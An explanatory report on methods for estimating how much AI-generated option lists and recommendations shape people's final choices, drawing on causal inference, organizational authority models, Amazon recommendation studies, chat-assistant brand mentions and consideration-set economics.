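# Estimating how much an AI-generated option set determines people's final choices

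## What it means for a list of options to determine a choice

Many AI systems leave the last step of a decision to a person. An online shop fills a page with recommendations, and the customer buys one of them. A recruiting tool ranks two hundred applicants, and a manager interviews the top six. In both cases a person formally makes the decision, but the system has already determined which options that person is likely to look at. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have several methods for estimating the causal effect of this earlier step on the outcome.

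The option set is the group of alternatives that a system shows a person, such as a shortlist or the products a chat assistant names. The consideration set is the group of alternatives the person weighs. It may be smaller or larger than the option set, and economists sometimes infer it from people's choices alone.

Suppose a manager needs a packaging supplier, and forty firms could do the job. The manager asks an AI assistant for three of them and picks the first, Supplier A. How much did the list determine that choice?

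We can say how much a list determined a choice only after choosing a baseline condition to compare it with, and the answer depends on that baseline. Suppose the manager, given a free afternoon, would have gone through all forty suppliers and still chosen A. Compared with the full catalogue, the list saved an afternoon but did not change the choice. Suppose also that the manager was too busy to ever open the catalogue and, without the assistant, would have reordered from last year's supplier. The list then changed the choice completely compared with having no list.

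The answer is different with other baselines. If someone drew three suppliers at random from the forty, A would be among them only 7.5% of the time, and the manager could not have picked A from the other lists. The assistant's selection therefore had a very large effect compared with a random list, but none compared with a list from an experienced purchasing colleague, who would also have put A first.

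All of these statements can be true of the same manager at once, and which one is relevant depends on who is asking. A company deciding whether to pay for the assistant needs to know what its managers would do without it. A supplier who never appears on the lists will care more about the full catalogue. Someone replacing a purchasing department with software should compare the AI's lists with the department's.

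### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Statisticians handle such comparisons with potential outcomes. A manager's potential outcomes are the supplier they would choose if they saw the assistant's list and the supplier they would choose under the baseline condition. The list has a causal effect on that manager's choice if the two differ. Nobody can observe both, because the manager either sees the list or does not. Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning many people to the two conditions. The groups are then alike on average, so a difference between their choices, beyond what chance would produce, is an effect of the list.

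Suppose a large company runs such a trial with 2,000 managers. The assistant picks three names for each manager, but only half of the managers see their list. The other half choose from the full catalogue of forty.

Of the managers who see a list, 90% pick a supplier on it. The fraction of choices that fall on recommended options is called the share from recommendations. Any company can compute it from its existing records, without an experiment, and it is often the only figure available. On its own, it doesn't measure the list's effect, because some of those managers would have picked the same supplier anyway.

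Among the managers who work from the catalogue, 70% pick one of the three suppliers the assistant would have listed for them. The causal effect of the list on choosing a listed supplier is therefore 20 percentage points relative to the full catalogue, and it would differ with another baseline.

The assistant leaves Supplier K off every list. Among managers who choose from the full catalogue, 8% choose K. Among managers given a list, only 1% do, after looking for K themselves. This drop of seven percentage points is exclusion, the effect of leaving an alternative out of the option set. An analyst who studied only what managers did with their lists would miss it.

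Finally, the override rate, the fraction of cases in which a person decides against the system's recommendation, depends on what counts as the recommendation. If it is the first name on the list, the override rate is 35%, because 35% of the managers with a list pick something else. If it is the whole list, the rate is 10%, because a manager who picks the third name has rejected the assistant's ranking but still chosen from its list. Under either definition, a low override rate can come from managers who agreed all along or from managers who never checked, a problem that becomes serious when the person deciding is a judge.

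So a single trial yields 90%, 20 points, 7 points, and either 35% or 10%. A vendor and a critic could report different figures from this list as the assistant's influence, and both would be correct.

### How many choices changed

An experiment measures the rate at which each group chooses something, and many different patterns of individual change can produce the same two rates. An effect of 20 points therefore does not show that the list changed the choice of one manager in five.

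*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example from online testing in which half of users click when they see version A of a page, and half click when they see version B. The average effect of changing the version is zero. This could be because the change affected nobody, or because it led half of all users to click who otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking. The data would be the same in both cases.

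It is still possible to say how many choices could have changed, at the least and at the most. Reduce the outcome to two possibilities, "chose Supplier A" and "chose something else". Let *p* be the share of managers who choose A with the list and *q* the share who choose A under the baseline condition. There are then four types of manager: those who choose A either way, those who choose A only with the list, those who choose A only without it, and those who never choose A. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, set out the same four types for patients who might recover with or without a treatment, and show that a randomized trial leaves exactly one number free. Call that number *t*, the share who choose A either way. Once *t* is fixed, everything else follows:

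- *p* − *t* choose A only because of the list
- *q* − *t* would have chosen A but choose something else because of the list
- the share of changed choices is the sum of these, *p* + *q* − 2*t*

The share who choose A either way, *t*, is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. It is at least *p* + *q* − 1, or zero if that is negative, because if the two rates add up to more than 100%, some managers must belong to both groups. Putting the largest possible *t* into the formula gives the minimum share of changed choices, which is the absolute difference between *p* and *q*. The smallest possible *t* gives the maximum, which is the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

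Suppose 60% of managers choose A with the list and 40% choose it without the list. The share of managers whose choice depends on the list is then between 20% and 100%. The table shows three populations that would each produce these two rates.

| Type of manager | Fewest changes | Choices with and without the list unrelated | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A either way | 40% | 24% | 0% |
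| Chooses A only with the list | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Chooses A only without the list | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Never chooses A | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| **Choice changed** | **20%** | **52%** | **100%** |

A bigger trial would estimate the 60% and the 40% more precisely, but the range would still run from 20% to 100%, because randomization doesn't show how the two potential choices are related within the same person. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) makes the same point about a closely related quantity, the share of people a treatment harms, and adds that this share reaches its limits only in extreme populations. Here, the 20% minimum requires that the list move people in one direction only. With these rates, the 100% maximum requires that no manager would choose A both with the list and without it, which is hard to believe if supplier A has any real merit.

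One way to narrow the range is to defend the assumption that every manager has a stable ranking of the forty suppliers and applies it to whatever list they see. A manager who would pick A out of forty would then also pick A out of three, as long as A is on the list. Nobody switches away from A, so the answer is exactly 20%. But the assumption fails if the assistant describes a rival so favourably that the manager's ranking changes, and persuasive description is a good part of what a chat assistant adds to a bare list.

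Kallus shows that the range also generally narrows when the analyst can divide people into groups by characteristics recorded beforehand. Suppose that half of the managers have bought packaging before, and that 90% of these choose A with the list and 70% without it. Among the newcomers, the rates are 30% and 10%. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%. But within each group, the share of changed choices must be between 20% and 40%, so the same limits hold for everyone together. With the same number of managers, the range has shrunk from 80 points to 20.

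Zhang and Richardson mention a cross-over study, in which the same person goes through both conditions, as another source of information. This design is awkward for studying the choice of a supplier, since a manager who has just gone through forty names will read a list of three differently from one who hasn't.

The two-way outcome also hides some changes. If the list moves a manager from Supplier D to Supplier E, both choices count as "something else". With more than two alternatives, the minimum share of choices that changed is half the sum of the absolute differences between each alternative's share with the list and its share without it. If three suppliers get 50%, 30% and 20% of choices with the list and 20%, 30% and 50% without it, at least 30% of choices changed, but an analyst who tracked only the second supplier would see no difference.

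### Formal and real authority

Organizations faced a version of this problem before AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal, such as a chief executive, can always overrule a subordinate, but either of them may fail to learn what the possible projects are worth. An informed principal picks the project they prefer, while an uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal is probably decent and a blind pick could be disastrous. If the principal is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, independently, then in 72% of cases the principal approves the subordinate's proposal without knowing what it is worth. Overload and urgency raise that figure because they leave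 the principal less able to investigate. If the two would favour the same project 90% of the time, the principal will overrule the subordinate in fewer than 2% of cases.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a person working with an AI. When the person holds the right to decide, they follow the AI's recommendation whenever they have not worked out the answer themselves. The better the AI, the less reason they have to make the effort. In a simple version of the model, where the AI's preferred option is worth 80% as much to the person as their own favourite, raising the AI's chance of having an answer from 50% to 90% cuts the person's chance of working it out from 60% to 28%. The AI's recommendation then determines about 65% of decisions instead of 20%, even though the person's formal authority is unchanged.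 These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of real managers' behaviour.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to option sets: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. In the development records of the language model *Atria Dawn* (2026), 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters had an AI propose and a human select, the most common pattern, and 85.5% had a human make the final choice. The developers take this as a sign that authority stayed with the researchers, though they also warn that each decision now rests on more AI work than one person can closely inspect. The 85.5% is good evidence of who chose last, but without a baseline condition it cannot show how many of those choices would have been different if the researchers had drawn up the options themselves.

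Requiring a person's approval also does not ensure that they have much influence on the choice. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, but a gate may do little more than rubber-stamp. No order can be placed without the manager's click, yet the manager may have had little to do with where the order went. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a practical test in which approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

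### The power to set the agenda

Political scientists and economists have studied the same power in elections. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, consider an official who alone may propose a budget, which voters then accept or reject. If they reject it, a fall-back budget fixed by law takes effect. Suppose that the median voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. With a fall-back of 80, this voter will accept anything up to 120. With a fall-back of 40, they will accept anything up to 160, so an official who wants the largest possible budget will propose 160. The official can therefore get a larger budget when the fall-back is worse for voters, even though the voters have the last word and vote in their own interest. Romer and Rosenthal point to Oregon, where school boards needed voters'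 approval to spend more than a legal limit derived from each district's spending around 1916. The limits varied widely between districts, so voters considering the same kind of proposal faced very different fall-backs.

For the manager, the fall-back is whatever happens after rejecting all three names. If asking for three more takes ten seconds, the list has little influence on the choice. If the alternative is two days of phone calls, the manager will accept a mediocre supplier. The fall-back is what the manager can still do after seeing the list, so it differs from the baseline condition, in which the list never arrived. The comparison with elections is also limited, because Romer and Rosenthal assume an official who always wants to spend more, and an assistant may have no comparable slant toward any supplier. Their model shows how much influence an agenda setter can have, but whether an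 AI system uses that influence is a separate empirical question.

### Influence and harm

A large effect is not evidence of harm, because a good list ought to change some choices. The manager asked for help because forty suppliers were too many to compare. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal is better off approving a decent proposal than doing nothing. Park counts widening the option set among the main attractions of AI in management, because coming up with alternatives is often harder than choosing among them. An assistant that names a supplier the manager had never heard of has a large causal effect and may help the manager considerably.

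Judging whether the influence was good requires comparing a second outcome, such as price or late deliveries, across the same randomized groups. If 5% of orders arrive late among managers with the list and 8% among those without it, the list helped on average. Some managers may still have ended up with a worse supplier than they would have found alone. Kallus shows that, for outcomes of this kind, an experiment can put limits on the number of such managers but usually cannot determine it exactly.

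## Amazon's recommendations and chat assistants' brand mentions: what would have happened anyway

In a set of browsing records from 2013 and 2014, about 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came through a click on a recommendation. This share, which counts page visits rather than purchases, doesn't measure how much traffic the recommendations produced, because some visitors might have reached the same pages anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a winter hat recommended on the same page and clicks on it. The visit to the hat's page counts toward the 30%, but a person shopping for gloves may well want other winter clothes, and might have searched for a hat and reached the same page without the recommendation.

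The researchers call this problem correlated demand, meaning that people interested in one product also tend to be interested in the products recommended beside it. Amazon uses these patterns to build its "Customers who bought this also bought" list. The better a system predicts what shoppers want, the more often it will recommend things they would have found on their own, and the more a count of clicks will overstate its effect. In the Amazon data, the share ranged from just under 30% for books to over half for shoes and clothing. Recommendations may have influenced shoe shoppers more, or people buying shoes may simply look at many pairs.

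### A natural experiment on Amazon

The obvious test is to switch recommendations off for randomly chosen customers. Only Amazon could do that, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a natural experiment, an event in ordinary life that roughly mimics random assignment. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million Internet Explorer users who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records covered 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for the link a visitor had followed, so the researchers could separate recommendation clicks from direct visits, which came from searching or other browsing.

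The researchers looked for sudden jumps in visits to a single product. During a jump, many more people than usual see the recommendations on the product's page, and some click on them. But a jump is not enough on its own, because whatever caused it may also have raised interest in the recommended products. In January 2013, for example, the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote the book *Tenth of December*, whose Amazon page also recommended his earlier books. Some viewers who clicked on those may have become curious about his work in general and would have searched for the earlier books anyway. The researchers therefore kept only jumps during which direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly flat, which suggests that interest in them had not risen for some other reason.

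A day's visits to a product counted as a jump if they were at least five times each of the product's median, the previous day's figure and the previous week's average, and came from at least ten different visitors. This gave 4,774 jumps across 4,126 products. Direct visits to the recommended products could then vary by no more than 30% of the jump's size, and about 90% of the jumps met this condition.

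For each product, the estimate is a simple ratio:

causal click rate = extra recommendation clicks ÷ extra visits to the product's page

Suppose the gloves' page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on the hat. One day a celebrity wears the gloves, and the page gets 600 visits and 27 clicks on the hat, while direct visits to the hat's page stay the same. The 500 extra visits brought 15 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 3%. On an ordinary day with 100 visits, the recommendation therefore causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks. At least 9, or 75%, are convenience clicks, Sharma and colleagues' term for clicks by people who would have reached the hat without the link. Three is a maximum because the calculation applies the 3% rate to all 100 visitors, including those who were going to look for a hat anyway.

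The real jumps were mostly smaller than this one. Most involved fewer than 100 visits and many produced no recommendation clicks, so the researchers pooled the products to estimate the share of clicks that the recommendations caused. Their causal click rate was also about 3%, and they concluded that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have occurred without the recommendations. For e-books and toys, a simple count gave a click rate of more than 15%, but the causal rate was 5% or lower.

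### How far to trust the 75%

The calculation assumes that interest in the hat is flat if direct traffic to it is flat. The 30% allowance is fairly loose, because direct visits to the hat in the example could vary by up to 150 a day, and there are only 15 extra clicks to explain. If interest in hats did rise along with the crowd, some of those 15 would be convenience clicks too. The recommendation would then have caused fewer than 3 of the ordinary 12 clicks, and the 75% would be too low.

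The more worrying assumption is that the crowd responds to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. People who came to glance at a celebrity's gloves may not click on anything else. The 3% would then understate the recommendation's effect on ordinary shoppers, and the 75% would be too high. Economists call such a figure a local average treatment effect, because it describes only the people the event brought in. Sharma and colleagues found that, based on browsing histories, visitors during the jumps were if anything somewhat more interested in the product's category than visitors at other times. The results also barely changed when they left out the holiday season. These findings make it less likely that the crowd was made up of idle onlookers, although a browsing history is a crude guide to why someone opened a page.

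In a later paper, *Split-door criterion* (2016), Sharma, Hofman and Watts used a method that doesn't need jumps. They searched the same records for 15-day periods in which visits to a product and direct visits to a product recommended beside it rose and fell independently of each other. In over 7,000 such cases the click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% across all the pairs of products. They estimate that 50% to 80% of the clicks, depending on the category, would have happened anyway. The method relies on a different, untestable assumption that any hidden interest drawing people to both the first product and the recommendation also shows up in direct visits to the recommended product. The two estimates agree, which makes the methods more credible, but both describe the same toolbar users on the same site.

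Both also have a narrow baseline, in which one recommendation disappears from one page and the rest of Amazon stays the same. If Amazon removed every recommendation, customers would presumably get used to searching more. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect the whole system to have a smaller effect than their estimate implies.

### Comparison with randomized tests

If the recommendations caused a quarter of the 30%, they caused roughly 8% of all visits to product pages. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a 2012 experiment by Belluf, Xavier and Giglio, in which a Latin American shopping site randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users over a month. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since the two sites had different customers and the 8% assumes that a result for one type of Amazon recommendation holds for all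 of them.

In *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of Recommendations in the Mobile Internet*, Jannach and Hegelich (2009) randomly divided more than 155,000 customers of a German mobile games portal into seven groups, each with its own way of ordering the games. The best method sold up to 3.6% more games than the control group's lists, which the portal's staff had put together by hand. The 3.6% is therefore the gain from replacing a person's selection with an algorithm's. Removing the lists altogether could have quite a different effect.

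This experiment also shows that interest in a product can be a poor predictor of sales. In the "My Recommendations" section, customers opened more games when the method matched games to their past tastes than when they saw a plain bestseller or top-rated list, but they did not download significantly more. Across the whole portal, however, the same method produced the largest rise in sales.

*How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* reports an experiment at an online bookseller that measured purchases with and without personalized recommendations. It found that recommendations raised customers' propensity to buy by 12.4% and the value of their baskets by 1.7%, largely by changing which products they considered. This is compatible with the Amazon finding, because even if most clicks on recommendations are convenience clicks, the rest can still lead to a worthwhile number of sales.

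The 75% figure describes one list as it worked more than a decade ago, and Amazon did not tailor that list to the individual visitor. Amazon's customers can now also ask a chat assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which had over 400 million users in a year, according to company figures reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Correlated demand is just as much of a problem when measuring the influence of a chat answer.

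### Brands named in a chat answer

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites a measurement that roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 were requests for products and services. A typical answer to a question about running watches might name Garmin, Coros and Polar. The person then searches for one of them in a new tab, and neither the search engine nor the shop has any record that an assistant was involved. Counting clicks overstated the effect of Amazon's recommendations, but with chat assistants it would miss most of the visits that follow an answer.

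Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, avoided this problem by using a panel of people in two English-speaking markets who had agreed to share their web browsing and their ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations. For each brand named in an answer, the researchers checked whether the person searched for it on Google, visited its website or opened a page for it at a retailer during the next seven days. They compared this with the same person's behaviour in seven-day periods starting 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer. Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences between them, such as how much they shop online.

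It doesn't remove differences between one week and another. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes a one-day advertising campaign on Yahoo's site. People's searches related to the brand roughly doubled on the day they saw the advertisement, and the advertiser could have mistakenly credited the advertisement with the whole increase. But searches rose almost as much in a randomly chosen control group that saw an irrelevant advertisement, and the real effect was 5.1%. People see advertisements on days when they are online, and on those days they do more of everything. Iannelli and Ai found the same pattern with chat assistants, with visits to news, social media and video sites also rising after conversations.

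Another problem is that many mentions are incidental and involve existing customers. For example, an assistant might explain what to do with "your Netflix download" to someone who already uses Netflix and would visit its site the next day anyway. When Iannelli and Ai pooled all mentions, visits to the brand's own site rose by 2.37 percentage points. But in the three days before the mention, visits were already 1.68 points higher than in earlier weeks. Subtracting this earlier rise and the small change for comparable brands left about half a point.

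For their main estimate, the researchers therefore kept only brands that the assistant had recommended, and only people who had not searched for the brand, visited its site or opened a retailer's page for it in the previous week. These people might still own the product or buy it in a shop. Because the exclusion guarantees none of this activity in the week before the answer, its absence is not evidence that they had no interest in the brand.

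The last comparison uses brands of the same kind that the answer did not name. If the person was in the mood to shop for watches, or spent more time online that week, searches for the unnamed brands should rise too.

| Within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise, in points | Rise after a passing mention | Rise for unnamed brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
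| Visit to the brand's site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Visit to a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The figures for unnamed brands come from the subset of answers for which the researchers had comparable rivals. In that subset, the recommended brands rose by 4.4, 2.7 and 0.8 points. The gap between recommended and unnamed brands is wide for searches and brand sites, but small enough for retailers' pages that the uncertainty ranges overlap.

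Across all mentions, searches rose by about as much for a brand named third or later as for the brand named first, so being in the option set seems to have mattered more than being at the top of it. The rises were much larger after ChatGPT's answers than after Gemini's, but they did not differ significantly among people who used both assistants. The overall gap therefore seems to come mostly from differences between the two assistants' users.

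### An intention formed during the conversation

None of these comparisons completely rules out correlated demand. Suppose someone hears a friend praise a Garmin watch over lunch. That afternoon they ask an assistant for a watch that suits long mountain runs, see Garmin among the answers, and look it up. They hadn't searched for Garmin in the previous week, and searches for Polar don't rise, yet they would have looked up Garmin even without the assistant's answer.

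Iannelli and Ai acknowledge this gap and say that closing it would take a randomized design. They narrow it with two checks. The rise in searches was still 4.3 points among people who had shown no interest in comparable brands during the previous week, and 3.4 points when the assistant brought up the brand before the user did. Neither check rules out the lunch conversation. Such coincidences are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 4.4 points and 0.6, but the data are not enough to tell how much of it they explain.

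The numbers also need to be treated with caution. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells analyses built on this kind of measurement and stands to gain if businesses believe that their existing tools miss the influence of chat assistants. They publish uncertainty ranges, such as 3.1 to 5.5 points for searches, but withhold the size of the panel as commercially sensitive.

In the follow-up *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) looked at individual products at twenty large online retailers. They focused on people who had not visited the store for at least a week before the assistant's answer. Within 24 hours, 2.07 of every 100 answers were followed by a visit to the named product's page, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when these people opened any product page at the store, 44% viewed a product from their own answer. The figure was 1.5% when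 the researchers substituted someone else's answer to a similar request about the same store, so people were probably not just landing on the store's most popular products.

The 44% and the 2.07 measure the same behaviour with different denominators. About 98 of every 100 answers were not followed by a visit to the named product within a day, so a company that quoted only the 44% would greatly overstate the assistant's influence.

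The follow-up is less informative about exclusion. Visits to products that the answer did not name also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to between 2.6 and 3.5, so people also looked beyond the assistant's suggestion. But finding out which watches the answer kept them from seeing would require knowing what they would have looked at that same afternoon without an assistant. Their browsing three weeks earlier cannot show this, because they were probably not shopping for a watch then.

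### From visits to purchases

These designs can show that a simple count of recommendation clicks greatly overstates the effect of recommendations, or that people look up a named brand much more than its unnamed rivals. Under the assumptions described above, they also give a rough estimate of the effect on visits. They cannot show what people would have bought, because the toolbar data did not identify purchases (Amazon encrypted those pages) and Iannelli and Ai had no order records from the shops.

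One also can't estimate purchases by multiplying the extra visits by the usual share of visitors who buy. Suppose an answer sends 20 extra people to the page for a watch, and two of them buy it. The browsing records don't show whether those two would otherwise have bought a rival watch or the same watch in a shop. If they would have bought the same watch, the answer changed where they bought it but not their final choice.

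Sales records from the shops provide only part of the missing evidence. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* covers 973 online shops and more than 50,000 purchases by people who arrived through a link in ChatGPT. But in Iannelli and Ai's follow-up, 89% of visits after an answer that made a recommendation showed no sign of such a link. A purchase that follows a click might also have happened without it. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports experiments with eBay's search advertising, which found no measurable short-term benefit from advertisements tied to searches for the brand's name. Lewis and colleagues explain that someone who types "ebay shoes" is very likely to buy shoes on eBay with or without the advertisement.

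Purchases are also much harder to study than visits because spending varies so much from person to person. Lewis and colleagues give a typical case in which customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and a successful campaign raises the average by 35 cents. A randomized trial with 200,000 customers would miss that effect about three times out of four, while one with two million would nearly always detect it. In observational data, a slight difference in spending habits between people who saw a recommendation and those who did not could easily exceed 35 cents.

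For chat assistants, Iannelli and Ai suggest randomizing which of several suitable products the assistant names. Praise for Garmin from a friend would then be equally common among people whose answer named Garmin and people whose answer named Polar. If researchers also had order data from the shops, they could compare what the two groups bought.

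## Medicare drug plans: inferring which options people considered

Order records can show that someone bought a Garmin watch, but not whether the person compared it with a Polar or never thought of Polar. For decades, economists and marketing researchers have tried to infer from people's choices which alternatives they considered, mostly in markets without AI. Their aim is to tell a product people dislike from one they never looked at.

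Most of this research assumes that people first narrow the alternatives to a consideration set, then pick their favourite from it. Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023), in *Consider or Choose?*, give the example of a traveller who finds five hundred hotels on a booking site, filters them by rating, price and number of stars, and compares the three that remain. They trace the idea to Howard and Sheth, who wrote about "evoked sets" in 1969. In 1978 Hauser calculated that consideration sets could explain nearly three-quarters of the variation in people's choices, compared with a quarter for a model based on preferences alone. The sets tend to be small. Hauser and Wernerfelt reported in 1990 that shoppers considered an average of 3.9 brands of deodorant, 4.0 of coffee and 3.3 of frozen dinners. One explanation is that people stop comparing brands when the likely gain no longer seems worth the effort.

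In 1977 Manski expressed the two stages in a single formula:

probability of choosing *j* = the sum, over all possible consideration sets, of (probability of the set) × (probability of choosing *j* from that set)

This sum can have many terms. Twelve alternatives can form 4,095 sets, but a sales record gives only twelve market shares, so analysts need some rule about how the sets form.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, propose a very simple one. A person notices each alternative with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and picks the best of those they notice. To choose a given alternative, the person must notice it and miss everything better:

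probability of choosing *a* = (attention to *a*) × (1 − attention to *b*) × (1 − attention to *c*) and so on, for every alternative that the person likes better than *a*

Suppose everyone ranks three suppliers in the order A, B, C, and notices them independently, with probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%. Only half choose A, even though everyone ranks it first, because the other half don't notice it. B gets 40%, because 80% of the people who miss A notice B. C gets 9%, and the remaining 1% notice none of the suppliers and buy nothing.

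An analyst can detect this by seeing how market shares change when a supplier leaves. If C leaves, the shares of A and B stay the same, because nobody who noticed either of them would have picked C. If A leaves, B's share doubles to 80%. So A must rank above B, and B above C. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices from enough different menus determine both the ranking and the attention probabilities. They also show that if attention to an alternative can vary freely with the other options on the menu, the model can fit any pattern of choices, so no data could refute it.

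### Two explanations for a 30% share

Outside a laboratory, analysts can rarely remove products to see what happens. If they know only that 30% of people choose a particular drug plan, they can't tell whether everyone considered the plan and 30% liked it best, or only 40% considered it and 75% of those liked it best.

The two cases differ in what would happen if an adviser showed the plan to everyone. If everyone had already considered it, its share would stay at 30%. If only 40% had considered it, its share would rise to 75%, so people's failure to consider the plan had lowered its share by 45 percentage points.

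The 75% figure assumes that the people who missed the plan have the same tastes as those who noticed it. That may be wrong, since people often notice a plan because it suits them. Showing the plan to the other 60% would leave its share at 30% if none of them wanted it, and raise it to 90% if all of them did.

Accurate purchase predictions also don't show that a model has correctly inferred which options people considered. Akchen and Mitrofanov tested a model in which people have no preferences among the options they consider and pick one at random. On grocery data, it predicted purchases about as well as models that assume far more elaborate preferences.

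Researchers have usually dealt with the problem by collecting extra data, such as by asking shoppers which brands they considered or tracking their eyes, or by finding something that affects whether people notice a product but not how much they like it. Advertising is a common candidate, though it may also make people like the product more. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, developed a method that needs neither. They also warn that a product's rank in search results, or the time a shopper spends looking at it, is only a correlate of consideration.

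### Why full attention makes demand symmetric

Their method starts from a property of standard choice models in which everyone considers every alternative. In these models, plan A gains as many customers when plan B's price rises by a dollar as plan B gains when plan A's price rises by a dollar.

The logit model, the most common model of this kind, shows why. Each plan has a weight, which is larger for more attractive plans and falls by a fixed fraction, *b*, for each extra dollar of price. A plan's market share is its weight divided by the total weight of all plans. When B's price rises by a dollar, B's weight falls by the fraction *b*. Since B accounts for a fraction of the total equal to its own share, the total weight falls by *b* × (B's share). A's weight has not changed, but it is now a larger part of a smaller total. For small changes, this gives:

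gain in A's share = *b* × (A's share) × (B's share)

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so B gains as much from a rise in A's price as A does from an equal rise in B's. If *b* is 1% per dollar, and A has 60% of the market and B has 20%, each would gain 0.12 percentage points from a one-dollar rise in the other's price.

The same property holds in many models besides logit. A small price change moves only people who are almost indifferent between the two plans, and these are the same people whichever plan's price changes. The main requirement is that people value a dollar equally whichever plan they spend it on.

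### How inattention breaks the symmetry

Now suppose that most people stay in last year's plan without looking at any others. In Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's default-specific model, a person is either "asleep" and keeps the default, or "awake" and compares all the plans. The probability of being awake depends on the default plan, because people start looking around when their own plan gets worse. Rival plans' prices don't affect this probability, since people who are asleep never see them.

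Suppose the default plan has one rival, and 20% of people compare the two while the rest keep the default. Half of those who compare choose the rival, giving it 10% of the market. If the rival raises its price by $10, its share among people who compare falls from 50% to 47.5%, and the default gains half a percentage point of the whole market. If the default raises its price by $10 instead, the rival's share among people who compare rises to 52.5%. The default's higher price also prompts more people to compare plans, raising their share from 20% to 22%. The rival ends up with 11.55% of the market, a gain of 1.55 points. If everyone compared plans, the two gains would be equal.

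The difference between them shows how strongly the default's price affects attention:

proportional rise in the number of people awake = (rival's gain when the default's price rises − default's gain when the rival's price rises) ÷ (rival's share)

In the example, this is 1.05 ÷ 10, or 10.5%. The true figure is 10%, because the share of people awake rose from 20% to 22%. The formula is slightly off because it is exact only for very small price changes.

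The formula gives the relative change in attention but not its level. A 10% rise could be from 20% to 22% or from 50% to 55%. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would consider other plans if the default became expensive enough, and work backwards from there. One could instead assume that the probability of considering other plans follows a particular S-shaped curve, and then two different default prices are enough to find the level.

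People who wake up and look beyond their default plan may still overlook some plans. In the alternative-specific model, each plan has its own probability of being noticed, which depends only on that plan's price and features. People notice each plan independently of the others, as in Manzini and Mariotti's rule, except for the default, which they always notice. A higher price can make a plan less appealing to those who notice it and also change how many people notice it. Only the change in attention creates an asymmetry. The Medicare study uses a hybrid model, in which people first wake up or stay asleep, and those who wake up notice only some of the plans.

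The method can miss inattention altogether. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl point out that demand stays symmetric if attention doesn't depend on the products' characteristics. If a broker tossed a coin for each plan to decide whether to mention it, clients would miss about half of the plans, including many they would have liked, but demand would still be symmetric. So although asymmetry is evidence of inattention, people may have overlooked some plans even when demand is symmetric.

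The assumption that people notice each plan independently of the others is also open to doubt. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues tested it in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), using an online experiment with 2,135 people and 12,297 choices. They varied which options were available and how much mental effort it took to understand them. Independent attention, combined with differing tastes, was consistent with the choices when the effort was greatest, but they rejected it at medium and low effort. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite this experiment in support of independence, but it supports independence only for the hardest choices.

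### A laboratory test with known sets

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method on choices where they knew which options people had considered. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and had them make 50 choices from random subsets of ten goods sold at the university bookstore, at prices that also varied at random. The students had to look at each screen for at least ten seconds before choosing. At the end, they received the item from one randomly drawn choice and whatever was left of the $25.

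The researchers had set the probability that each good would appear, and made a good more likely to appear when its price was higher, as a shop might do with its most profitable products. They then tried to recover these probabilities from the 7,450 choices, without using the record of which goods were on the screen.

A standard logit model that assumed students had chosen from all ten goods underestimated their sensitivity to price, because expensive goods had appeared more often and so sold more often. Its estimate was 0.054, less than a third of the 0.173 that the researchers obtained using the actual subsets. The alternative-specific model estimated price sensitivity at 0.196 or 0.157, depending on the estimation technique. It also estimated the effect of price on a good's chance of appearing at 0.137 or 0.133, close to the true value of 0.15.

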